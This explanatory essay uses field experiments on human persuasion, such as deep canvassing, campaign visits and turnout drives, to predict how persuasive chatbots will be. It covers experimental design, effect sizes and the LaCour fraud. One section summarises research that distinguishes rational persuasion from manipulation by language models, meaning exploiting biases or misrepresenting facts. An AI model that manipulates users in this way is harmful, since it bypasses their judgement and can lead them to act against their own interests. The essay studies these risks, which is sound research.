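# What field experiments on one-to-one persuasion predict about conversational AI influence

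## How researchers measure whether a conversation changed someone's mind

Researchers have studied for decades how much talking to someone can change their mind. Political scientists have sent canvassers to voters' doors and recorded the voters' opinions and votes afterwards. Psychologists have tested ways of counselling people who are ambivalent about changing a habit, and sociologists have followed religious groups as they won converts. In the newest studies, the persuader is often a chatbot, a program that uses a large language model to hold a written conversation. What can we learn about persuasion by chatbots from the earlier experiments with human persuaders?

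Much of the older work took place where persuasion normally happens, on doorsteps and over the phone, with people who weren't expecting to be contacted. Most chatbot experiments take place inside paid online surveys, so the older work is worth consulting about what chatbots will do outside a survey. But the numbers from the two kinds of study look similar and often mean different things, so any comparison has to start with how researchers get them.

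### Why chance decides who gets the conversation

Suppose a campaign talks to 200 voters and finds afterwards that they support its cause more than their neighbours do. The conversations may have persuaded them, or people who already leaned towards the cause may have been more willing to talk. Comparing the two groups more carefully afterwards will not separate these explanations, because willingness to talk is related to many things that nobody recorded.

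Researchers solve this problem by randomly assigning people to have the conversation (the treatment group) or not (the control group). Nickerson (2005) explains in *Scalable Protocols Offer Efficient Design for Field Experiments* that random assignment balances the other causes of the outcome across the groups on average, including those nobody can measure. Any later difference between the groups then reflects the effect of the conversation plus some chance variation, which is smaller when the groups are larger.

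### A doorstep experiment from first survey to last

For door-to-door studies, Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon (2017), in *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes*, recommend writing to registered voters and inviting them to an online baseline survey, which records what each person thinks before the conversation. Kalla and Broockman (2020), in *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation*, used this design to study conversations about unauthorised immigrants in Tennessee and California. They wrote to 217,600 voters, of whom 7,870 completed the baseline survey, and then randomly assigned the respondents, by household, to one of three conversations. One included an exchange of personal stories, one left out the stories but kept the arguments, and one was a brief chat about something else.

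Canvassers from local organisations knocked on doors unannounced and reached 2,374 people. Follow-up surveys began four days, a month, and three to six months after the conversations, and 1,384 people answered the last one.

Researchers make the surveys look unrelated to the visit because people who connect the two may report what they think the researchers want to hear, which is known as a demand effect. In a study of conversations about abortion, Broockman and colleagues ran the survey under the name of the University of California, Berkeley, while the canvassers came from the Los Angeles LGBT Center. Kalla and Broockman read respondents' comments, questioned the canvassers, and found no sign that anyone had made the connection. The abortion study also found an effect of almost exactly zero, which would be odd if repeated surveys were enough to make people feign a change of mind.

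The baseline also lets researchers check who has stopped answering surveys. If phone calls for Hillary Clinton annoy Donald Trump's supporters so much that they stop responding, the people left in the treatment group will look more favourable to Clinton even though nobody has changed their mind.

### The placebo conversation

Most people don't answer the door when canvassers knock. Those who do probably differ from those who don't, so comparing them with the whole control group would lose the benefit of random assignment.

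One remedy is a placebo conversation, although Broockman and colleagues found that few earlier experiments of this kind had used one. Canvassers also visit the control group, but talk about an unrelated topic such as recycling. Researchers then compare people who answered the door and heard the persuasive script with those who answered and heard about recycling. Canvassers confirm who they are talking to before starting either script, so the topic cannot influence who counts as reached.

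Nickerson gives three conditions for a placebo design to work. The same kinds of people must complete both conversations, the placebo must not affect the outcome, and the same kinds of people must drop out of each group. Meeting one condition can make another harder to meet. His example is a test of whether political documentaries change beliefs, with the film *Shakespeare in Love* as the placebo. The romantic comedy is unlikely to change anyone's politics, but the people who will sit through it differ from those who will sit through a political documentary.

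A placebo conversation also doesn't have to be as long as the real one. Kalla and Broockman's placebo took about a minute, compared with eleven for the full conversation, so the researchers could identify who answers the door, but the control group didn't get as much friendly attention. Their five-minute version without stories comes closer to matching that attention.

### Effect per conversation and effect per person targeted

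Take an invented campaign. Canvassers knock on 1,000 doors, 200 people open, and each conversation moves the person five points towards the canvassers' cause. The effect per conversation is five points. The effect per person targeted is the average over everyone on the list, including the 800 who never heard a word:

$$\frac{200 \times 5 + 800 \times 0}{1000} = 1 \text{ point}$$

Both numbers are correct, but they answer different questions. The five-point effect shows whether talking works, while the one-point effect is more useful for deciding whether to pay for the canvass. Researchers who have no placebo group usually calculate the effect per conversation by dividing the overall effect by the contact rate. Here, dividing one point by 20% gives five points, provided that an unanswered knock changes nobody's mind. That figure still describes only people who open their doors, and we don't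 know how the conversation would have affected the other 800.

Low contact rates also make real effects hard to see. Using the same figures, a 20% contact rate and a five-point effect, Broockman and colleagues calculate that an experiment without a placebo would need about 80,000 survey responses to detect the effect reliably. If canvassers could reach everyone, 3,200 people would do. The reason lies in the variance of the estimated effect per conversation, which measures how far the estimate tends to stray from the truth. For $N$ people split evenly between two groups, a contact rate $A$, and answers whose own variance is $\sigma^2$, it is roughly

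$$\frac{4\sigma^2}{NA^2} \text{ without a placebo, and } \frac{4\sigma^2}{NA} \text{ with one.}$$

At a contact rate of 20%, the placebo cuts the variance to a fifth. In Nickerson's Denver experiment on voter turnout, rain and absent volunteers held the contact rate to 17%. The placebo comparison had a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 4 points, compared with 10 points for a comparison with households that canvassers had not visited. A null result from a small study without a placebo is therefore weak evidence that there was no effect.

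Some published figures fit neither category exactly. Kalla and Broockman's main estimates cover everyone who came to the door and confirmed their name, including people who ended the conversation moments later. These estimates are therefore lower than an effect per conversation and higher than an effect per person targeted.

### Points, standard deviations and share retained

Most AI studies measure agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, and a percentage point is one step on that scale. If average agreement rises from 50 to 55, the effect is five points, whether everyone moved a little or a few people moved a lot. In studies that count actions such as votes or signatures, a percentage point is a change in the share of people who acted, so a five-point effect on signatures means that five more people in every hundred signed. The two measures are not interchangeable, because a campaign could raise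 everyone's agreement by five points without gaining any votes.

To compare effects measured on different scales, researchers divide each effect by the standard deviation (SD), the typical spread of answers in a group. The result is often written *d*. If answers on a 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 25, a five-point shift is a *d* of 0.2. A *d* of 0.1 is small by convention, but an effect of about that size can still be visible. In Kalla and Broockman's study, a *d* of 0.09 on immigration policy corresponded to a rise from 29% to 33% in the share of inclusive policies that voters strongly supported.

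The share retained is the fraction of the immediate effect that remains at a later follow-up. If a conversation moves people ten points and four remain a month later, the share retained is 40%. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, report shares of 36% and 42% after one month for conversations with GPT-4o. They calculated both the immediate and the later effect from the people who answered both times, because otherwise a change in who responded could be mistaken for a change of mind. A high share retained doesn't guarantee a large lasting effect, since a twelve-point effect that shrinks to a quarter of its size is still larger than a two-point effect that lasts in full.

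### Opinions and actions

Most of these measures record what people say they think, but some experiments record what people do. Voter turnout is the cleanest such measure because American states keep public records of who voted, so nobody has to answer a follow-up survey. Chatbot researchers have had to create their own behavioural measures. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked participants to sign real petitions. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and completed every step. The chatbot versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures, so opinion experiments are a poor guide to which methods will change behaviour.

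### Persuasion and manipulation

A change in someone's answers does not show how the persuader produced it. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons and leaves the person free to weigh them. Manipulation gets around the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) puts more emphasis on concealment, describing manipulation as often covert, whereas persuasion can work through reasons that a person consciously evaluates.

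Researchers disagree about where to draw the line, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges. Personal stories are hard to classify. Kalla and Broockman cite research showing that people argue back less against a story than against an argument, partly because a story seems less like an attempt to persuade. A strict reader could call that getting around someone's judgement. But the canvassers in their study also explained why they supported the policy, so voters could weigh their reasons.

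Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish two harms. An attempt at manipulation does process harm even if it fails, because it doesn't respect the person's judgement. Manipulation does outcome harm when the person ends up believing or doing something against their own interests. Ratings taken before and after a conversation give evidence only about the outcome, and they don't separate the effects of honest moves from those of manipulative ones. To study the process, researchers have to go through the transcripts and count the manipulative moves.

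### The standard chatbot experiment

The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues is a good and very large example, with 76,977 participants in the United Kingdom. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Each participant rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. Those in the main treatment groups then had a text conversation of two to ten turns with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Immediately afterwards, participants answered the same questions again.

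The control group varies from study to study. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, which is the chatbot equivalent of a placebo conversation. Akbulut and colleagues had their control group read information cards that already favoured one side. Their estimates therefore show how much a chatbot adds to the effect of one-sided reading, which should be less than its effect relative to a neutral chat.

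In a survey experiment, unlike a doorstep study, researchers pay participants for their attention. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, follow the political scientist John Zaller in dividing persuasion into two steps: a person has to receive a message before they can accept it. Survey experiments skip the first step because nearly everyone in a treatment group has the conversation. The published figure is therefore an effect per conversation, and converting it to an effect per person targeted requires a contact rate that the experiment cannot provide.

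Pay does not fully explain why participants in the 2025 study kept talking, since they could leave after two turns and keep their fee but stayed for seven on average. People in doorstep studies are not paid to listen to the canvasser, although these studies have their own selection problem because canvassers visit only people who answered the baseline survey.

Chatbot experiments also tend to measure the main outcome in the same session, minutes after the first rating. Survey researchers have typically kept the two ratings as far apart as they could, according to *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments*, for fear that obvious repetition would bias the answers. A control group that answers twice helps correct for this, because any effect of repetition alone appears in both groups. It cannot correct for a wish to please that arises only in people who have just spent ten minutes with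 an obvious persuader. Follow-ups help with this problem because, as Hackenburg and colleagues argue in their 2026 comparison with human experts, an effect still present months later is hard to attribute to politeness. Kalla and Broockman first followed up four days after the visit, when some of the effect may already have faded, so it is fairer to compare a doorstep result with a chatbot's effect some days or weeks later.

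### Four views of what makes persuasion work

Research on human persuasion supports four views of how it works, and each suggests something different about chatbots. In deep canvassing, a canvasser and a voter spend about ten minutes exchanging personal stories without judgement. Studies of this method support the view that a good conversation changes minds, so a patient chatbot should do well. Experiments on ordinary campaign visits and calls suggest that most contact persuades almost no one, in which case most of what chatbots say will have little effect. Motivational interviewing is a counselling style that draws out a person's own reasons for changing instead of supplying them. Research on it supports the view that people persuade themselves, so a chatbot would do best to ask questions and listen. Studies of how cults recruit support the view that friendship comes before belief, which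 would make a chatbot's arguments matter less than whether anyone grows attached to it.

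## Deep canvassing: the case that a ten-minute conversation can change minds

The Los Angeles LGBT Center developed deep canvassing after Californians passed Proposition 8, the 2008 ballot measure that banned same-sex marriage in the state. Traditional canvassers ask a few questions to find out who supports them, then move on. Deep canvassers stay for a conversation in which they mostly listen. David Broockman, a political scientist who has repeatedly tested the method with Joshua Kalla, said in Scientific American's *How to Shift Anti-Transgender Attitudes* that the canvasser "does very little talking" and works rather like a therapist. He described the skill as getting the voter to do the mental work.

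Kalla and Broockman explain why this might succeed where arguing fails. People resist persuasion partly to protect their opinion of themselves. Changing your mind means admitting you were wrong, and giving way to a stranger can feel like falling for a trick. Criticism makes both worse. A canvasser who asks what a voter thinks, and doesn't condemn the answer, makes it easier for the voter to reconsider. Voters also have less to resist if they say the new conclusion aloud themselves.

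### One conversation, step by step

In the conversations about unauthorised immigrants that Kalla and Broockman studied in 2018, the canvasser typically knocked, asked for the voter by name, and asked for their opinion on an immigration policy and what considerations they saw on each side. Some of the answers were hostile to immigrants. The canvasser expressed interest and did not comment on the hostility.

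Next, the two people share stories about immigrants they have known, and canvassers who are immigrants talk about themselves. The canvasser then asks the voter to describe a time someone showed them compassion when they really needed it. The organisers tried out prompts for about six weeks before settling on this one. An earlier version asked about a time the voter had shown compassion to somebody else, but canvassers felt it did less to help voters understand what immigrants go through.

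The canvasser asks questions that invite the voter to connect the stories to the policy, hoping that the voter will say something at odds with their first answer. The canvasser waits until after this to correct common misconceptions and explain their own reasons for supporting the policy. Finally, the canvasser asks whether the conversation changed the voter's mind, and why. Of the people canvassers reached for this version, about 77% told a personal story and 70% stayed to the end.

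### A fabricated result and a real test

The first study to report large effects from such conversations was a fraud. In December 2014 the journal *Science* published a paper by Michael LaCour, a graduate student at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and Donald Green, a professor at Columbia University. The trial's registry entry (LaCour 2015, *When Contact Changes Minds*) describes an experiment in which 22 gay and 19 straight canvassers talked to 972 voters about same-sex marriage. The conversations supposedly lasted 22 minutes on average. Both groups of canvassers supposedly changed minds at first, but only the gay canvassers' effects were said to have lasted nine months and spread to other people in the household.

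Broockman and Kalla, then graduate students at Berkeley, admired the paper and wanted to extend it. When they launched a pilot in May 2015, far fewer people than they expected agreed to take the survey, so they phoned the firm they believed had recruited LaCour's respondents. The firm did not know of the project and had never employed anyone by the name they gave. In *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)*, Broockman, Kalla and Aronow (2015) report that the voters' initial feelings towards gay people, supposedly measured in Los Angeles County, were statistically indistinguishable from the answers to a 2012 national survey. The later answers looked like the first ones with random noise added, and none of the thousands of respondents departed meaningfully from that pattern. Anyone with the national survey data could have generated nearly the whole dataset on a computer.

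*Science* retracted the paper on 28 May. In *Editorial retraction*, McNutt (2015) wrote that LaCour had misrepresented the payments to respondents and the study's funding, and had not produced the original survey data. Green agreed to the retraction, but LaCour did not. The canvassers believed in their method but now had no measurement of whether it worked. One of them told the Daily Bruin (2015), UCLA's student newspaper, that the group still wanted "an honest assessment" of its conversations.

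*Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) tested deep canvassing in Miami. The county had recently banned discrimination against transgender people, and the Los Angeles LGBT Center and SAVE, a South Florida LGBT organisation, feared a backlash. Broockman and Kalla wrote to 68,378 voters and randomly assigned the 1,825 who completed a baseline survey to a conversation about transgender people or a placebo conversation about recycling. Fifty-six canvassers, 15 of them transgender, reached 501 people across both groups. In the conversations about transgender people, canvassers asked voters to recall a time they were judged for being different, then helped them compare it with what transgender people experience.

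The conversations warmed feelings towards transgender people by about 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. By comparison, Americans' feelings towards gay men and lesbians warmed by 8.5 points from 1998 to 2012. The difference between the experimental groups was still there three months later, when 385 people answered the last survey. Transgender and other canvassers both produced lasting effects, so the experiment did not support LaCour's fabricated finding that the canvasser had to belong to the group being discussed.

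The evidence on policy is weaker. In the first two follow-up surveys, people who had heard the persuasive script were no more likely than the recycling group to support the anti-discrimination law. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many in the recycling group did not know what "transgender" meant, so they registered a plan to define the word in the third survey. With the definition included, people who had heard the persuasive script were more supportive by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers then showed everyone a television advertisement attacking such laws. Support fell in both groups but the gap remained, and it was still there at three months, when the advertisement's effect had faded. These results are encouraging, but the researchers changed the question midway, and some of the results pass only a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted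 direction and is easier to pass.

### With stories and without them

The Miami script combined a video, a definition, arguments, stories and a lot of listening, so its success could have come from any of them. In their 2020 paper, Kalla and Broockman report three experiments that varied the conversation. The 230 canvassers reached 6,869 voters in seven places, again including the placebo groups. The table compares the results with those from Miami. The third column gives the average effect across everyone who identified themselves at the door or on the phone, and the fourth estimates the effect per conversation among people who got as far as giving their opinion.

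| Topic and place | Content of the conversation | Effect on everyone reached (*d*) | Effect per conversation (*d*) | Last follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender people, Miami doorsteps | Stories from voter, canvasser and video, plus arguments | 0.16 | 0.22 | 3 months |
| Immigration, doorsteps | Stories from voter and canvasser, plus arguments | 0.08 | 0.12 | 3 to 6 months |
| Immigration, doorsteps | Arguments alone | 0.02 | 0.03 | 3 to 6 months |
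| Transgender people, doorsteps | Stories from voter, canvasser and video, plus arguments | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1 month |
| Transgender people, doorsteps | Story from video, plus arguments | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1 month |
| Transgender people, phone | Stories from voter and canvasser, plus arguments | 0.04 | 0.08 | 1 month |

The two immigration rows are the best evidence for the view. Canvassers in both groups corrected the same misconceptions and gave the same reasons for supporting immigrants, but only one group also exchanged stories with voters. Those voters became less prejudiced and more supportive of inclusive policies, and they remained so for over four months, while President Trump was warning voters about a caravan of migrants approaching the border. The effect in the other group was too small to distinguish from zero.

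Arguments may still have had an effect, since the data are compatible with one of around 0.05. The difference between the two versions was also clearer in some surveys than in others. A month after the conversations, it had shrunk to 0.04 on policy, which chance could easily explain. The version with stories was also about twice as long, so length might account for some of the difference. Kalla and Broockman reply that longer conversations did no better in their second experiment, where adding the voter's and canvasser's own stories to the video lengthened the visit from 7.7 to 10.5 minutes. That reply is only partly convincing, because both the shorter and the longer visits contained a story.

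The phone result was about half the doorstep result, and much of the gap comes from people who confirmed their names but never reached the conversation. Among those who reached it, the effect was 0.08, compared with 0.10 at the door. Canvassing by phone instead of in person therefore seems to have reduced the number of listeners more than it reduced the effect on those who listened.

Miami remains the outlier, as the later effects on attitudes towards transgender people were about half as large, even though the conversations had much the same elements. Kalla and Broockman had predicted a drop before the experiment because the new partner organisations had little experience with long conversations. The first small study of a method also often overestimates its effect, and I would expect a new campaign to get something closer to the later figures.

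### Which part of the conversation does the work

Broockman and Kalla first thought the Miami conversations worked because voters recalled being judged themselves and so came to see things from a transgender person's perspective. The video-only version in the table cast doubt on this. Canvassers showed voters a clip of a transgender woman describing how a restaurant manager had tried to force her to use the men's restroom, but they did not ask for the voter's own story or share their own. The effect was about the same, although the experiment was too small to rule out a meaningful difference.

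Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, followed this up with three field studies and a survey experiment. They separated perspective-getting, in which voters hear about the experiences of someone in the group, from prompts that ask voters to do the imagining themselves. Leaving out those prompts did not reduce the effects, so the question about compassion, which canvassers had been trained to concentrate on, was probably not what changed people's minds about immigrants.

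Kalla had described listening without judgement as one of the method's crucial elements, according to KFF Health News, but the earlier experiments had never varied it separately from the stories. *Listen for a change?* (Santoro and colleagues, 2025) tested the two separately. Trained canvassers held video conversations of about ten minutes with 1,485 Americans about unauthorised immigration. The researchers randomised whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, independently, whether the canvasser practised high-quality, non-judgemental listening. This produced all four combinations, so they could measure each element's effect and whether the story worked better when the canvasser listened well.

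The story reduced prejudice and changed policy attitudes just as well without the good listening, and its effects lasted until the final survey five weeks later. Participants did notice the listening. They thought better of the canvassers who practised it and processed the conversation more. Listening was supposed to persuade partly through these two effects, so the result is stronger evidence against the theory than a null result from canvassers who had listened badly.

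Moin and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Listening Training to Bridge Divides*, did find signs of attitude change after people with opposing views trained in listening, but they call their design only "semi-causal", and it shouldn't outweigh a large randomised experiment. A better defence of listening is that it might keep a doorstep conversation going long enough for the canvasser to tell the story, since a voter who feels judged can shut the door. Santoro and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this because its participants had already agreed to talk in a scheduled video call.

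Canvassers can also use what they hear to choose their arguments. In *Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation*, Kalla, Levine and Broockman (2022) report an experiment with 1,034 voters and 52 canvassers for Planned Parenthood of Northern New England. In conversations about abortion, the canvassers listened for the moral values that each voter emphasised, such as freedom or compassion, and fitted their appeal to those values. The conversations had large effects on voters' interest in taking action, with some evidence that they also changed views on policy.

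The Los Angeles LGBT Center's earlier conversations about abortion had no effect, but tailoring may not explain the difference. The two experiments used different organisations in different parts of the country, and the comparison between them isn't randomised. Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues tested tailoring more directly, with written messages about climate change and 3,455 participants. Matching a message to each person's most important moral value brought modest gains. Most liberals and conservatives shared the same top value, care and compassion, which suggests that a canvasser could often guess a person's top value without listening to them first.

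### How far the evidence reaches

The effects are small, as Kalla and Broockman acknowledge. In the immigration experiment, the share of inclusive policies that voters supported at all rose by 2.2 percentage points, which falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. At that rate, a campaign needs to talk to about 45 people at their doors to gain one supporter for a given policy. At eleven minutes each, that takes roughly eight hours, not counting walking and unanswered knocks. But most door-to-door persuasion programmes have had no measurable effect, so a campaign may not have a better option. The time required would also matter less to a persuader whose time costs almost nothing.

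The people in these experiments were also unusual. Fewer than 3% of the voters who received a letter in Miami joined the study, and canvassers reached 27% of those who joined. In the immigration experiment, the people who completed the final survey were somewhat older, whiter and more politically active than the voters on the original list. Reweighting the answers to match that list usually made the estimated effects larger, which suggests that differences in age and race didn't inflate them. But reweighting can't correct for willingness to talk to strangers, which the voter file doesn't record.

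Most of the evidence also comes from one pair of researchers. Kalla said in Retraction Watch's *10 years after the downfall of a same-sex marriage canvassing study* (2025) that he and Broockman had run "at least nine or 10 replications" on various issues. Replications by other researchers, with different habits and partner organisations, would be stronger evidence. The pair's record does give some grounds for trust. They exposed the fraud in their own field, published a null result on abortion, and later undercut their own first explanation of why the method works.

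*Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?* (Brock-Petroshius and Gilens, 2025) reports a test by other researchers, whose canvassers tried to build support for jailing fewer people. Half of the persuasive conversations explicitly discussed racism against Black Americans in the criminal justice system, and the other half left race out. Both versions increased support a week later, even though explicit talk about racism often has no effect or backfires. But the gains had limited durability, both after people saw an opposing message and six months after the conversation. In Miami, the gap between the groups had survived an attack advertisement. The short-term effect therefore seems to transfer to a new team and topic better than the durability does.

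One possible reason is the choice of issue. The statistician Andrew Gelman, writing about the Miami study in the political science blog The Monkey Cage, suggested that the canvassers may have been "pushing at an open door". Opinion on transgender rights was new and moving quickly, so some voters might have changed their minds soon anyway, whereas national opinion on abortion had hardly moved in decades. The first abortion experiment and the incarceration study both fit his suggestion fairly well. The immigration experiment fits it less well, because attitudes to immigration are strong and usually hard to shift.

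Nearly all deep canvassing has been for progressive causes. People's Action Institute (2020), for example, describes a programme to persuade rural voters on universal healthcare and immigrant rights. Kalla said in WABE's *A new way to talk about abortion?* that conservative groups could also use the method, and the theory doesn't rule this out. A crime victim's story might harden attitudes just as an immigrant's story softens them. None of these experiments tested this, though, and none had both sides canvassing the same voters, which might cancel out the effects. Kalla and Broockman also doubt that the method suits issues such as climate change, where personal stories are harder to find.

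### What the view predicts for a chatbot

If deep canvassing is a good guide, a chatbot that tells people about the experiences of a real person should change their attitudes more than one that spends the same time on facts and arguments. The doorstep experiments suggest that, among people who have the conversation, the effect should be about 0.1 standard deviations some days later, or 2.5 points on a 0 to 100 scale if answers have a standard deviation of 25. The prediction is wrong if arguments alone work as well as stories, and a much larger effect from arguments would suggest that chatbots persuade in some other way.

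The effect should also last. In the immigration experiment, the effects on policy views and prejudice after three to six months were each about 70% as large as in the first survey. These estimates are noisy, and the incarceration study gives a reason to expect less. Still, if a story-telling chatbot's effect vanished within a month, that would fit the human evidence poorly.

Santoro and colleagues' experiment on listening suggests that a patient, non-judgemental chatbot would be better liked than a brusque one telling the same story, but no more persuasive, except perhaps by keeping people in the conversation. In 2016, proponents of deep canvassing would have expected it to be more persuasive.

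The storyteller is the hardest part of deep canvassing to reproduce, because a chatbot has no immigrant friends and has never needed anyone's compassion. The video experiment suggests that this may not matter, since the woman in the clip was a stranger to both canvasser and voter. But voters saw her tell her own story, and a person had come to their door to show them the video. Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*, have begun testing a chatbot canvasser on the same topic. If people discount a true story because a machine passes it on, the door-to-door results will overstate what chatbots can do with this method.

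## Campaign visits and calls: the case that most contact persuades almost no one

Few campaigns canvass the way the Los Angeles LGBT Center does. Most have volunteers read out talking points and move on to the next name, and they do this on a huge scale. Barack Obama's re-election campaign claimed 125 million volunteer calls and door knocks in 2012 (Nickerson 2025, *Persuasion and Persistence*).

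Kalla and Broockman (2017) concluded in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact on Americans' choice of candidate is zero. They had also worked on deep canvassing, so they had no obvious stake in finding that persuasion fails.

### Forty-nine experiments

Kalla and Broockman looked for every public study that could credibly isolate the effect of campaign contact or advertising on votes. Most were randomised experiments. They also wrote to mailing lists and researchers asking for unpublished work, and ended up with 40 studies. They converted each result into percentage points of support for the candidate, used the effect per conversation where they could, and ignored effects on subgroups that researchers had picked out after seeing the data. They averaged the results, giving more weight to the more precise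 ones.

Contact in the last two months before a general election had an average effect of 0.13 percentage points, or about one vote for every 800 people. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from -0.29 to 0.55. Experiments that randomised whole precincts and used official vote counts instead of surveys had an average effect of -0.02 points.

This average combines visits and calls with mail, television and online advertisements, so it is less informative about conversations than it looks. The published margins of error imply that a single mail experiment carries about 70% of the weight. The eight existing studies of personal contact averaged minus two points with a standard error of 1.7, which is too imprecise to support a firm conclusion.

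Kalla and Broockman therefore added nine studies from 2015 and 2016 with Working America, which canvasses door to door across the country. Its canvassers asked voters which issue mattered most to them and whom they supported, then explained the candidates' records on that issue. The experiments used a baseline survey and a placebo conversation, as the deep canvassing studies did. Those that measured support within two months of the 2016 election found an average effect of -0.005 standard deviations, and the data rule out anything much above 0.03. The deep canvassing conversations about immigration had an effect of 0.08 among everyone reached.

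Pooling the old and new studies of personal contact gives an estimated effect of 0.58 percentage points, with an interval from -0.50 to 1.66. This is the most useful estimate for thinking about chatbots. It amounts to about one vote per 170 conversations, or one per 60 at the top of the interval.

Poor canvassing doesn't explain the result. Working America's visits in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary raised support for its candidate by about 11 points, measured a week later. In North Carolina in 2016, its canvassers raised turnout by nearly two points, more than door-to-door programmes usually do.

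### When campaigns do change votes

Campaigns can persuade people well before a general election, but the effect doesn't seem to last until the vote. Kalla and Broockman found four cases in which researchers measured the effect of early contact twice. In three of them, researchers also tested the same kind of contact close to the election. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

| Race and type of contact | Early contact, measured soon after | Early contact, measured later | Late contact, measured soon after |
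|---|---|---|---|
| State legislature, mail | 3.0 | -0.7 | 1.6 |
| Governor, television | 5.4 | -0.2 | 1.2 |
| US Senate in Ohio, doorsteps | 5.9 | -0.2 | -0.8 |
| State legislature special election, doorsteps | 5.8 | 1.9 | not measured |

Only the effects in the first column of figures are statistically significant. The later estimates have standard errors of up to 3.4 points, so any one of them could miss a modest lasting effect. The case for decay depends on all four showing the same pattern.

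Nickerson's experiment for the Obama campaign gives a better idea of the timing. In January and February 2012, volunteers dialled about 345,000 numbers in 19 states and completed about 55,000 calls. A separate survey firm, which didn't know about the experiment, interviewed voters two to five days after the attempted call. Among people who chose one of the two major-party candidates, a completed call raised support for Obama by 5.3 points. Six to ten weeks later, about 80% of the initial effect remained, although the follow-up was small and its estimate of five points had a standard error of 4.3. A survey in June, five months before the election, found no effect.

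That is a long time for the effect of one phone call to last, and it suggests that the effects of conversations fade more slowly than those of television advertisements, which had disappeared within a week in the governor's race. But the campaign needed votes in November. The average effect over the whole calling list was also much smaller than 5.3 points, because volunteers completed calls with only 16% of the people they tried. If the calls worked equally well on everyone who took them, that average was less than one point.

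Contact also works better when people can't tell from the ballot which side their party is on. In votes on ballot measures, the average effect was 3.2 points, with an interval from 1.4 to 5.0. Kalla and Broockman say this is also true of primaries, where all the candidates belong to one party. The average effect there was 4.5 points, but the interval runs from -1.4 to 10.4, so the evidence for primaries is weaker than they suggest.

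The last exception comes when a campaign finds the few voters who can be moved. In Oregon in 2008, a pro-choice group surveyed voters and then wrote only to those who shared its view, many of whom didn't realise that their Republican senator was not consistently pro-choice. The letters raised support for his opponent by 3.9 points. Working America used an experiment to find persuadable voters in North Carolina. Its leaflets about a law restricting which bathrooms transgender people could use seemed to move Black voters towards the Democratic candidate for governor and white voters away from him. The organisation then removed many white voters from its list.

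In a brief for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that in one state's presidential race, targeting based on early experiments gained Working America 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polling and intuition. The evidence that the retargeted canvassing worked comes from a non-randomised comparison between changes in opinion among voters whom canvassers reached and changes among other voters. Opinions in the two groups might have changed differently even without the canvassing.

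### Why a general election is so hard to influence

A campaign can change someone's vote by telling them something new or by getting them to give more weight to something they already know. Kalla and Broockman argue that neither works well late in a general election. By then, voters have heard most of what the campaign could tell them and remember the parts they care about. New information about a candidate's positions also gives few people a reason to switch, because most voters already agree with their own party on the issues they have opinions about.

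Emphasizing one issue fails for a different reason. A caller who talks about jobs in February may lead someone to judge the president on jobs. In October, the same person hears about jobs, taxes, immigration and the candidates' characters from both sides every day, so another reminder adds little, and the party label is an easy way to choose among these considerations. The effect of the February call wears off for the same reason.

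If visits persuaded voters, the visited group would differ from the control group even while both heard from the rival campaign, because an opponent who doesn't know which voters are in the control group can't direct a reply only at those who were visited. The lack of difference therefore can't be explained by the old argument that rival campaigns persuade voters but cancel each other out. Too many earlier visits don't explain it either, since the vast majority of voters in the Working America studies had received no other persuasive visit at home.

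Primaries and ballot measures are often hard-fought too, which suggests that party labels matter more than competition alone. In North Carolina, Working America's canvassers left leaflets about two races at the same doors. The effect was 0.18 standard deviations in a nonpartisan race for the state supreme court and 0.07 in the race for governor. The larger effect in the nonpartisan race fits this explanation, but the gap is small enough to be due to chance.

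All these experiments measure the effect of one more contact. Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that many effects too small to detect could add up over a whole campaign. They also found little evidence on television and digital advertising, and they conducted most of their own studies in 2016, an unusual year.

### Getting supporters to the polls

Canvassers have been better at getting people to vote than at changing whom they vote for. Gerber and Green (2000), in *The Effects of Canvassing, Telephone Calls, and Direct Mail on Voter Turnout*, tested nonpartisan appeals on about 30,000 registered voters in New Haven, Connecticut, before the November 1998 election. Personal visits raised turnout by nearly nine percentage points, according to the Institute of Development Studies' *How to increase voter turnout*. In later experiments in six American cities, visits raised it by up to 14 points.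 The average effect of visits in Europe is much smaller.

*The Effects of Canvassing, Phone Calls, and Direct Mail on Voter Turnout*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL, reports that the New Haven callers gave people the same information as the canvassers, but only the visits changed behaviour. A visit may make the message easier to remember, or show that someone thinks the election important enough to come to the door. Researchers disputed some of the original findings, and Gerber and Green later published a correction, so the nine points are best read as a first estimate. Nickerson notes that volunteers' calls have also raised turnout in some experiments, but less consistently than visits.

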